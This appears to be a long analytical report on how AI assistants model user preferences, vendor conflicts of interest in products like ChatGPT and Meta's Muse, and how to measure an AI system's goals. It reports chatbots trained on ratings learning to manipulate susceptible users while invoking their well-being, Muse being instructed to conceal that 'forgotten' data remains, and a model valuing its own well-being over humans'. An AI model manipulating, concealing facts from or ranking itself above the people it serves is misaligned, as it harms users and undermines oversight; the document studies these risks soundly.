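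Gauthier and colleagues found a reason for the asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts and seeing their posts after the algorithm was turned off. Removing a preference model may therefore not undo its effects, which matters for how researchers test these models. Opinions shifted in the same direction across a mixed group of users, so the study is good evidence that a feed can influence opinions but weaker evidence that feeds amplify what each person already liked. Only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may be unusual.

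Other experiments found little or no effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study done with Meta during the 2020 election, in which a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on political attitudes, although people used the platforms less. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports two more null results from those platforms, one from showing people fewer like-minded sources and one from showing them fewer reshared posts. The X result may help explain these findings, because most of the experiments removed something people had lived with for years.

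In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change people's opinions, using their own copy of YouTube. After each video, people chose the next from four suggestions. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others the suggestions were evenly split. Across four experiments with 8,883 people, the suggestions changed what people watched but barely moved their opinions on gun control or the minimum wage. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

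The average effect can be small even when a few people change a lot. If a feed shifted 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and no one else, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations. The margin of error on the overall result in the X experiment was about 0.09 either way, so an effect of that size would have been too small to detect. A chatbot that had learned to manipulate only its most susceptible users, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, could pass all of these tests.

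Short-term effects on emotion are easier to find. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that people felt worse about their political opponents right after reading posts chosen to maximise engagement than after reading posts in chronological order. In a more recent experiment, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds, which affected how those people felt about the other side. Neither result shows a lasting change, and a researcher told Science Media Centre Spain that the second experiment's effects may look larger than usual because it ran during the most heated phase of the 2024 election.

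The experiments don't support the idea that feeds quickly transform most people's politics, but they offer reasonable evidence that feeds can shift some opinions and habits over weeks. Political convictions are probably harder to change than a taste in podcasts, so the null results may be less reassuring about whether Ana's assistant could change her tastes than about whether feeds could change her vote.

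### All advice changes people

A defender of preference models can accept that acting on them changes people's preferences and reply that every adviser changes the people he advises. A friend who lends Ana novels alters her taste in books, and nobody calls that manipulation. Objecting to all influence would rule out most kinds of help. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence can be the whole purpose of a system, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

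An assistant can change Ana's preferences by informing, persuading or steering her. It informs her when it gives her a relevant fact that she can check, such as that the 6.30 train arrives only twenty minutes before her meeting. If she then prefers to travel the evening before, she can say why. It persuades her when it argues openly for a conclusion, so she knows what it is recommending and can reject the argument. It steers her when it changes what she wants without offering a reason, as the podcast queue does by selecting what she hears.

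The wording of a message doesn't always show whether it was chosen to help the user or to get a better rating. A good travel agent might also ask a customer whether she really wants to go to New York in this weather. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment asked because training had favoured replies that avoided bad ratings. The user didn't know that her booking had failed. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either. When the researchers let their chatbots write out their reasoning, the harmful advice nearly always came with an appeal to the user's well-being.

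An assistant can also influence a person more often and more selectively than a friend can. In the podcast example, a single episode moves Ana by 4.5 points, no more than a friend might, but ten move her by 29. Ana knows her friend's tastes and can allow for them, whereas the assistant presents its choice as her own taste. A developer can also train the assistant on the reactions of thousands of people until it uses whatever works, and has more reason to do so if the company earns more when they keep listening.

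One way to judge a change in Ana's preferences is to ask whether it would last if she found out how it came about. If she learned that she had heard ten crime podcasts because of a guess made with 55% confidence, she might be happy to carry on, or she might want to try history again. This test detects steering that depends on her not noticing, but it would miss a case like Bob's, since he might be grateful for his conversion.

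### Earlier, later or better-informed preferences

If Ana at the start and Ana at the end disagree about whether a change was good, somebody has to decide which view counts. Using her earlier preferences would protect her from being talked into things, but would also prevent a tutor from giving her an unexpected love of mathematics. Using her later preferences would justify almost any change that succeeded in altering them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead, so she eats badly and is content.

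The most attractive standard is what a person would want if she were well informed. It works for Alice, whose contentment depends on not thinking about her health. It is weaker when both sets of preferences are equally well informed. Ana can know everything about crime and history podcasts and still like whichever she has heard more of. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics of their examples can't show which influence is legitimate. Bob's numbers would also fit a man who hates his first run and then comes to love running, and many people would want a coach to get him through that first run.

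The runner and Bob seem to differ in whether they agreed to that kind of change. A man who asks a coach to make him a runner has agreed to the unpleasant first week, but one who opens a video site to watch football has not agreed to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express preferences about being influenced, and suggest adding one. Ana can already state hers to the assistant. She can say "Help me get to like history podcasts" to ask it to change her tastes, or "play me what I'd have picked anyway" to tell it not to try.

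Even so, an assistant with the second instruction couldn't follow it just by predicting well, because queuing crime every time would score well on accuracy but break the rule. The assistant would have to vary what it queued to match her original mix, or leave the queue empty and let her choose.

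## Whom does the preference model serve when the vendor has interests of its own?

Ana can tell her assistant not to change her tastes, but the company that runs the assistant also has a stake in what she buys. A hotel may pay for each guest the assistant sends, or a shop may pay to appear among its suggestions. Even without such payments, the company wants her to keep using its product.

### One booking with a commission

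Ana needs a hotel in Barcelona, and her assistant has found two. It estimates that Hotel A is worth 8.0 to her and Hotel B 7.5. Hotel B also pays the vendor a commission of 1, measured on the same scale. An assistant that considers only Ana recommends A. If the vendor gives the commission *c* a weight *w*, the assistant ranks the hotels by

$$\text{score} = u + w\,c$$

where *u* is the hotel's estimated value to Ana. Hotel A still scores 8.0 and B scores 7.5 + *w*, so the recommendation flips once *w* is above 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, B wins by 8.1 to 8.0. The vendor gains 1 and Ana loses 0.5. She sees a recommendation for a decent hotel near her meeting, and everything in it may be true. She would need the scores to find out that A suited her better.

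A vendor can get the same result without putting a commission into the ranking formula:

| Where the vendor's interest enters | What happens to Ana's booking |
|---|---|
| Ranking rule | The software adds 0.6 for the commission, and B wins |
| Training target | Developers reward the model for bookings that earn commission, and it learns to describe those hotels more warmly |
| System instructions (text the vendor gives the model, which users normally don't see) | The vendor tells the model to prefer partner hotels when the options are close, and the model decides what counts as close |
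| Default partners | Hotel C, worth 8.4 to Ana, has no deal with the vendor, so the assistant never considers it |
| Memory | The software doesn't keep her remark about hating street noise, so the estimate for B rises from 7.5 to 8.2 |

An auditor who checked only the ranking formula would miss the last four cases. The memory case is the hardest to catch, because the assistant ranks the hotels honestly but uses a preference model that is wrong in the vendor's favour.

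Even a small weight on the commission can change what the assistant picks, because its estimates are uncertain. Suppose its estimate of the gap between A and B has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With no commission, it picks B by mistake 31% of the time. A weight of 0.3 would not change the choice if the estimates were exact, but with this error it raises B's share to 42%. Ana would need about 140 such bookings to detect the difference reliably, or nearly six years at two trips a month, and she would also have to know that B's share without the commission was 31%. A researcher could detect it much faster by sending the same request thousands of times with the commission switched on and off, but only the vendor can switch it off.

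When a vendor's preference enters through the training target, there may be no separate component to switch off, because the preference is in the model's parameters. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, chatbots learned from their reward alone to talk users out of trips. A vendor that rewarded completed purchases could likewise train an assistant to push sales without intending to.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

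In May 2024 Sam Altman called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI's business, according to Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* (2026). OpenAI announced ads in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. By August the ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that ads may appear to adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. Plus, Pro and the business plans have none. Ads are labelled and appear below the answer, which advertisers can't change. OpenAI ranks eligible ads partly by relevance and partly by each advertiser's bid. Under this design, ChatGPT would recommend Hotel A to Ana and show her a labelled ad for Hotel B underneath, which she can ignore.

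That is much better than a hidden weight, if the separation is real. Hindustan Times pointed out in January that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's claims. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them, but it didn't publish the figures.

When personalisation is on, OpenAI may use a person's past chats and memories, as well as the current conversation, to choose ads. The preference model that helps ChatGPT answer Ana can therefore also help an advertiser reach her. Depending on plan and region, memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't say on its ads page whether it excludes memories that came from a user's email.

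Reports differ on whether OpenAI personalises ads by default. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) says that OpenAI will ask people to opt in, while Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* describes personalisation as something users have to switch off. The rules may vary by region, and the default matters because most people keep whatever setting they start with. OpenAI has held back personalised ads in Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which includes Ana's Spain. People who switch personalisation off still see ads matched to their current conversation. OpenAI doesn't show ads near conversations about health or politics.

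Advertisers don't receive chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks, but they can upload their own data. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*, reporting an investigation by 404 Media, says that advertisers can upload email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. A list has to match more than 25,000 accounts before an advertiser can target the people on it with ads, though a shorter list can be used to exclude people from seeing them. OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes the files within a day and that advertisers don't learn who matched. A hotel chain could reach its past guests this way without learning anything new about Ana.

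### Product suggestions and commissions

ChatGPT's product suggestions are part of the answer, so a commercial influence there would be harder to spot than an ad. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* explains that ChatGPT chooses products based on the user's request and context such as memory. If a user has said she dislikes clowns, ChatGPT may leave clown outfits out of a search for dog costumes. It ranks merchants by factors such as price, availability, quality, and whether they make the product.

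Until November, OpenAI also said on that page that ChatGPT selected the results independently and that they were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* reported that the sentence had been removed. OpenAI now says there only that "product results are not ads" and refers readers to its description of the selection process. The cynical reading, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For*, is that OpenAI is making room for marketing deals to influence recommendations.

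A more innocent explanation is that the old sentence may have become inaccurate even if nobody has paid for a better place. Much of ChatGPT's product information comes from business partners, including a catalogue that Shopify supplies for its merchants. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reported that a growing share of the picks came from such feeds. ChatGPT may find a merchant's products more easily if they are in a partner's feed. Either way, OpenAI has withdrawn an assurance that users could have held it to.

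OpenAI's position on commissions has also changed. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI adds shopping features to ChatGPT Search* reports that OpenAI took no commission on sales when it launched shopping results in 2025. That September, it announced a checkout inside ChatGPT, from which it hoped to earn commissions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reports that hardly any merchants joined and that OpenAI pulled back. Purchases now go through the apps of partners such as Instacart, Expedia and Booking.com, which keep some or all of the money OpenAI had expected. OpenAI's current shopping page doesn't mention commissions.

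OpenAI offers its dots agents to paying users. They launched on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*) and later reached Plus. None of these plans has ads. A free version would raise the question of whether an agent that spends a user's money should also carry advertising.

### What Meta says about Muse

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so people have looked closely at what it does with data from its agent, Muse. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse doesn't share conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its ad systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that the product contains no advertising. Muse is free for most uses, and heavier users can buy a subscription.

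Meta has a different policy for Meta AI, the older chatbot in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. MacRumors' *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025) explains that from 16 December 2025 Meta would use those conversations to help choose the ads and posts people see, with no way to opt out. Someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking may see ads for boots. Meta excludes sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and at first it left out the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Someone could easily use both products without knowing that Meta uses only the Meta AI chats for advertising.

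The promise about Muse also has limits:

- Muse's activity on other companies' sites may indirectly affect the ads a user sees, as Meta acknowledges according to Arab48's *ميوز" من "ميتا" ينشئ ملفات تفصيلية عن أفراد العائلة والأصدقاء والزملاء* (2026). This is presumably because many shops report visits to Meta for advertising purposes.
- Meta could read the data if it chose to. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, citing WIRED, says that company policy bars access but the technology doesn't. Meta plans a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds.
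- Interactions with Muse help develop Meta's AI unless the user switches this off. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that the company first removes details such as names and phone numbers, and that it doesn't use interactions containing private messages.

An independent researcher extracted Muse's instructions by chatting with it, and they show how a vendor's text can affect what a user learns. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise*, reporting an investigation by TIME, says that Muse updates its profile of the user every hour. It infers goals she hasn't stated and notes which prompts work on her, for instance that she responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. Muse agents can pass on lessons about which nudges persuade people, after removing identifying details.

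TIME also found that when a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message may remain, and that Muse's instructions tell it not to highlight this. Meta didn't dispute the findings and said that Muse remembers what users choose to share. Users can open Muse's files and check. But a user who asks her agent to forget something wants to know whether it is gone, and even with no advertiser involved, the vendor has told the agent not to draw attention to the answer.

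### Companies that have ruled advertising out

Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point. An unsigned Intelligibberish blog post, *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), quotes the line from its Super Bowl campaign: "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, is only for paying subscribers, according to The Indian Express. Mistral, a French AI company, makes a narrower promise. It says in *Do you use my conversations with Vibe to show me ads?* that it doesn't use conversations with its assistant for advertising, although its partners' cookies may bring up ads on other websites.

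| Product | The company's stated position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | Labelled ads below answers, chosen partly from memory when personalisation is on |
| ChatGPT Plus, Pro and business plans, including dots | No ads |
| Meta AI | Conversations help choose ads in most countries |
| Muse | No ads inside the product, and no sharing of conversations with ad systems |
| Claude, including Duet | No ads |
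| Mistral's Vibe | No use of conversations for ads |

Companies revise promises like these, as OpenAI did. The promises also cover only advertising. A company with no advertisers still gains when people use its assistant more, renew their subscriptions, or buy through a partner.

### When a company measures use instead of satisfaction

Social media feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes and replies, already have this problem. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more hostility towards users' political opponents. When asked, users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked.

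The feed was therefore good at predicting what people would do, but worse at predicting what they would say they wanted. The company earned more when people stayed and could measure engagement cheaply, so no advertiser had to interfere with the ranking for this to happen. Ana's choices had replaced her stated preferences as the target because targeting them was better for business.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what people said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts from their own side. A company should choose the measure that serves its users best, but investors ask about engagement figures, which gives the company a reason to choose a different one.

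OpenAI says that it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. But its evidence that people accept the ads includes a low rate of dismissals, which, like time spent, is a measure of behaviour. People may leave an ad alone because they find it useful, or because dismissing it takes more effort than scrolling past. A survey like the one Milli and colleagues used would help to distinguish these reasons.

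### The case for advertising

OpenAI argues that somebody has to pay for the computers behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. The Decoder reports that only about 5% of users pay. Samantha Jacobson, who runs monetisation partnerships at OpenAI, said at a conference covered by Digiday that ads cover the cost of serving people who can't pay. She also said that OpenAI would protect consumer trust at the expense of revenue. Digiday's reporter was sceptical, noting that Facebook and Google had made similar pledges, and expected the real test to come when OpenAI's target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue gets harder to reach.

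The economic argument for a biased assistant is stronger than its critics often allow. Suppose a point on Ana's hotel scale is worth €5 to her, so a flipped recommendation costs her €2.50. If a third of her 24 bookings a year flip, she loses €20, while a subscription at €15 a month would cost her €180. Many people would choose the biased assistant if someone explained the terms, and a person who can't spare €180 may have no other way to get an assistant. For larger decisions, bias can cost more than the subscription: a €200,000 mortgage at a rate 0.1 percentage points too high costs about €200 extra a year.

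Even so, this supports labelled ads but not hidden commissions. A labelled ad below the answer also brings in money, and it leaves Ana with the recommendation that suits her best. A vendor that prefers to give commissions a hidden weight must believe that users would reject some of the bookings if they knew about it. OpenAI also offers a free version without ads, with fewer messages and features, so some users can avoid ads by accepting those limits.

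### When a shop turns the assistant away

Retailers also have an interest in Ana's purchases. On 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse from its retail site after Meta declined to stop the agent from accessing it, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Shoppers who send Muse there see pop-up notices that its use violates Amazon's terms. Amazon argues that an outside application that buys things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps and travel agencies do.

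Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* gives Amazon's more specific complaints, that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta had said that Muse uses stored credentials without the model seeing them. Both claims about credentials could be true, since Meta's system stores the password even if the model never reads it. Amazon has a fair point about identification, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't easily investigate a fraudulent order.

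Amazon sells its own shopping agents and earns money from ads that an agent may never look at. The Business Times notes that agents could take customers to other shops, which would cost Amazon sales and advertising revenue. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Digital Trends reports that a court ruling has weakened Amazon's claim under federal anti-hacking law, though the company could still rely on its terms of use. According to a headline in TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

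Amazon has commercial ties to OpenAI despite the block. It holds a $15 billion stake in OpenAI, according to The Decoder. *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026) reports a deal that opened ChatGPT's ads to Amazon's advertisers. Amazon has also begun selling Conversational Briefs, which AdExchanger describes as a way for brands to pay to affect what AI search tools produce. An assistant that discloses its own commissions could still pass on a recommendation that a brand paid someone else to influence.

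The dispute affects Ana in the same way as the default partners in the table. If the cheapest suitcase is on Amazon and her agent can't go there, it will recommend the best one it can reach. The agent should tell her that it didn't look on Amazon, which would do the vendor no harm beyond slight embarrassment.

People who never chose to use an assistant also have interests at stake. Muse's profiles cover the user's family, friends and colleagues, including past disagreements between them. Meta says it doesn't link information about non-users to any Meta account, or store it in a way that would let the company reasonably identify them. But if Ana's business partner uses Muse, his agent may keep notes on how best to deal with her, and she has no settings page where she can correct them.

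### A duty of loyalty

The law has long dealt with people who act for others and could profit from it. In common-law countries, an agent owes his principal a duty of loyalty. A human travel agent acting for Ana has to put her interests first in the matters she has entrusted to him. He can't keep a secret commission from a hotel, but she can agree to a commission if he tells her the relevant facts.

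This rule suits the hotel example well, because Ana would only have to prove that the vendor took the money without telling her, not that Hotel A was better. Applying it to AI assistants is harder. A program can't owe a legal duty, so the duty would have to fall on the vendor, and it isn't settled whether a company that supplies hotel-booking software is legally its customer's agent. Many human travel sellers legally act for the airline or the hotel. A vendor could also put Ana's consent to the commission in terms of service that she never reads. Lawmakers could remove these doubts by imposing the duty directly on companies that sell assistants that can spend a user's money, and by requiring separate consent for commissions.

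A legal duty would not settle the harder cases. A court can trace a commission because it is a payment, but it would take an audit of the kind described above, with access to the vendor's systems, to find a training target that slightly favours longer conversations or a memory system that fails to store remarks that would have lost a sale.

### Telling Ana about the payment

Disclosure is the most common remedy, and EU consumer law already requires companies that rank products in response to a search to disclose when payment has raised a product's ranking. This rule works less well for an assistant that returns a single hotel than for a page of results, where a label can appear beside each paid entry and the user can see the unpaid ones. A user who reads "We may earn a commission" learns that a conflict of interest exists, but not whether it affected the recommendation.

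A better notice would include the alternative. Before Ana approves the booking, the assistant could show her "Hotel B, which pays us €12. Without that payment we would have suggested Hotel A." The vendor's software can produce this by ranking the hotels a second time with *w* set to zero. This method wouldn't work for a preference trained into the model, because there would be no weight to remove. Few vendors would volunteer such a notice, since they would lose most of the bookings they had gained by favoring hotels that pay commission. The notice also depends on Ana reading the request, and people who approve many requests tend not to read them.

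### Paying for the assistant or running it at home

A subscription removes the vendor's need for advertisers and gives it a reason to please Ana, who is paying. But the vendor can still have commercial partners, and it gains an interest in making her reluctant to leave. If paying were the only remedy, loyal assistants would go to people who can afford them, and the 95% of ChatGPT's users who don't pay would still have an assistant whose vendor has conflicting interests.

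Ana could instead run an open model on her own computer to keep her memory file away from any vendor. She would have to maintain it herself, and today's best models are too large for a home computer. The model would still carry whatever its developer trained into it, and the shops it visited could still block it or show it paid results. Meta's planned encryption would stop the company from reading Ana's data, but Meta would still write the software that uses that data to choose a hotel. An assistant could offer privacy or loyalty without the other.

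### Taking the record elsewhere

Ana would have more power over a vendor if she could move her preference record to a rival. Business Today reports that Muse users can export copies of their files, and according to Arab48 they can also upload their conversation history from another assistant. EU data protection law gives people a right to move the data they have provided from one service to another. Regulators interpret this to include observed data, such as a list of past bookings, but not the conclusions a company has drawn from it. A written profile is easy to move, but the two weights that Meta Reward Modeling stores for each person would be useless in another company's model.

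Portability would also let Ana give two assistants the same record and request and compare the hotels they chose. A difference wouldn't prove that either vendor was biased, since unbiased models often disagree, but if one assistant regularly favored one chain, she would have reason to ask why.

The record may already reflect the first vendor's interests. If Ana has stayed at Hotel B eight times because her old assistant recommended it to earn the vendor a commission, a new assistant will count all eight stays as her own choices unless the export marks which ones the old assistant recommended and what the vendor earned from them.

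## When would inferred goals count as the system's own?

Ana's new assistant would treat her eight stays at Hotel B as evidence that she likes it and book a ninth. She never chose the hotel, and the new vendor earns nothing from her stays. Whether "get Ana into Hotel B" is now the assistant's own goal depends on what a goal is, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about that.

### Three accounts of a goal

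On the *behavioural view*, a system has a goal if assuming it has that goal predicts its behaviour well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and applied it even to thermostats. If we can best predict the assistant's bookings by assuming it wants Ana in Hotel B, then on this view it does want that, whatever is going on inside it.

On the *structural view*, a goal also has to exist inside the system in the right form. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that wanting something means having an internal representation of it that plays a particular part in causing action. The AI researcher Richard Ngo's list of what makes a system goal-directed includes planning, self-awareness and flexibility. On this view, a line of text about Hotel B would count as the system's own goal only if the model reading it used it to plan.

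On the *origin view*, a goal belongs to whoever supplied it. The philosopher John Searle argued that the purposes a computer seems to have exist only in the minds of the people who program and use it. Dennett replied with a story about someone who wants to be frozen for centuries and builds a robot to guard his capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, so it makes plans that its builder never imagined. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals still belong only to its builder, then human goals belong only to the genes that built human beings.

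Three familiar cases show how much these views can differ. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because someone set the dial to 20, and it has no plan for reaching that temperature. An employee may pursue a sales target ingeniously, but he will drop it when he changes jobs. A trustee manages other people's money under written terms whose author may be dead. He has to follow the terms even if he thinks they are foolish, and nobody supposes that they express his own wishes.

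Ana's assistant has something in common with all three. She can reset it as easily as a thermostat, it works out its own methods as an employee does, and it relies on a record of what someone wanted, as a trustee does.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

A rock that happens to fit a pipe will block it, but blocking the pipe isn't the rock's goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this intuition into a causal definition, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

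Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time, and going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse starts going left. It also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

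The same method separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

An experimenter could do this to Ana's assistant by telling it that a colleague is going to Barcelona in her place, so a ticket in her name will make no difference to her. If the assistant still buys one because the note reads "prefers trains", matching the note has become an end in itself. Most assistants built on a language model would presumably not buy the ticket, but a simple program that buys one whenever a meeting appears still would.

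Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which would change only if someone retrained them. This gives the origin view some support, since much of a simple system's goal-directedness comes from its makers. Similarly, if a vendor retrains Ana's assistant whenever the vendor's revenue falls, the assistant and the vendor together adapt to revenue, even if revenue plays no part in the assistant's own decisions.

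Such a goal can be hard to notice in a system that uses a preference model. Researchers had proposed scoring a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not raise its score. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually train such a model on past clicks, which people made after the recommendations had influenced them. If people began to react differently to extreme content, the next version of the model would change, and so would the recommendations. By the causal definition, the recommender then influences its users in a goal-directed way, although nobody gave it that goal.

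### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

The causal definition says whether a system is an agent, but it gives no measure of how strongly the system pursues a particular goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, supply one based on Dennett's view. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this function" predicts its decisions. For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

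$$\mathrm{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\big], \qquad \pi_\beta(d)\propto e^{\beta U(d)}$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. *D* is the option the system takes, *U* is the utility function under test, and β sets how reliably the hypothetical optimiser picks the better option. MEG is the prediction score at the β that best predicts the system, minus the score for random guessing. A mouse that goes towards the cheese every time scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

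Suppose Ana's assistant chooses between train and flight for 20 trips. The note and her real wishes agree on ten of them and disagree on the other ten. The assistant follows the note on 18 trips and does what she wants instead on two of the trips where they disagree, so it matches her wishes on 12 trips. The hypothesis "it follows the note" then scores 0.37, and "it follows her wishes" scores 0.02. If the engineer had looked only at the ten trips where the note and her wishes agree, all of which the assistant got right, both hypotheses would have scored 0.69.

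The score has several limits:

- A system that reliably avoids something scores as high as one that reliably pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for avoidance.
- The engineer has to include the instruction among the things measured. An assistant that buys trains for half its users and flights for the rest looks aimless until someone compares the tickets with each user's note.
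- Any system with fixed behaviour gets a perfect score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model against its own output reveals nothing.
- The score describes behaviour in the situations tested, and two goals that agree there may separate elsewhere.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in a small grid world, and they warn that computing it for large systems may be impractical.

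### Changing the wishes or the record

Together the two methods suggest a test, for which an engineer has to create situations where Ana's wishes and the record disagree, because ordinary use won't separate them. Kenton and colleagues run into this problem with the assistance game, where their procedure labels the human and the robot as a single agent when they share one utility function. They treat this as a flaw to fix, but it shows that experiments can't determine whose goal it is while the two goals are identical.

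The engineer can't control what Ana wants, so she would use a simulated traveller whose wishes she can set. She would change one thing at a time and repeat each trip often enough to average out random variation.

| What the engineer changes | An assistant that follows the record | An assistant that follows Ana's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana now wants to fly, and the note still says "train" | Keeps buying train tickets | Notices her complaints or asks, then buys flights |
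| The note now says "fly", and Ana still wants the train | Buys flights | Notices that the note doesn't fit what she says, asks, and goes back to trains |

The test is fair only if the assistant can find out that Ana has changed her mind, so the simulated Ana should answer questions, cancel tickets and complain as a real customer would.

Existing experiments cover parts of this. In *VitaBench 2.0*, an invented user's wishes changed when she gave up spicy food, but the assistant with retrieval memory kept fetching her old orders. When Dabas and colleagues changed the record but kept the task the same, the models' tool settings changed too. Both results suggest that many assistants follow the record more closely than the person, though neither experiment let a user push back over several trips.

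The assistant might also ignore both changes and keep booking the same thing. Its choice would then come from something else, perhaps a commission or the underlying language model.

### Does the language model add preferences of its own?

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone tells it about Ana, and it may bring leanings of its own to her trips. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim that large models have coherent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, much as a Bradley-Terry model turns choices into scores.

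Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of utilities explained larger models' choices better. Circular preferences, where a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% in the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activations, which is the kind of evidence needed under the structural view.

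Some of the values were alarming. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reply in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of choices proves little. If a model picks a quiet hotel over a central one, it should also pick an even quieter hotel over the central one. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if strengthening the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

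Models passed 59.5% of these comparisons on average, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. Models that compared two versions directly picked the stronger one 97.3% of the time, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the versions. Larger models weren't reliably better. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 passed 58.6%. Reasoning helped, raising the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25.3% to 58.2%.

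The test is strict, since a model fails if there is one small dip among seven versions, and Ajayi and colleagues found a clear upward trend in most cases. It is also lenient, because a model that ignores the changes altogether passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and its choices hardly varied from one version to the next. The study is good evidence that models' values are less coherent than the 2025 results suggested, but weaker evidence about which model is the most coherent.

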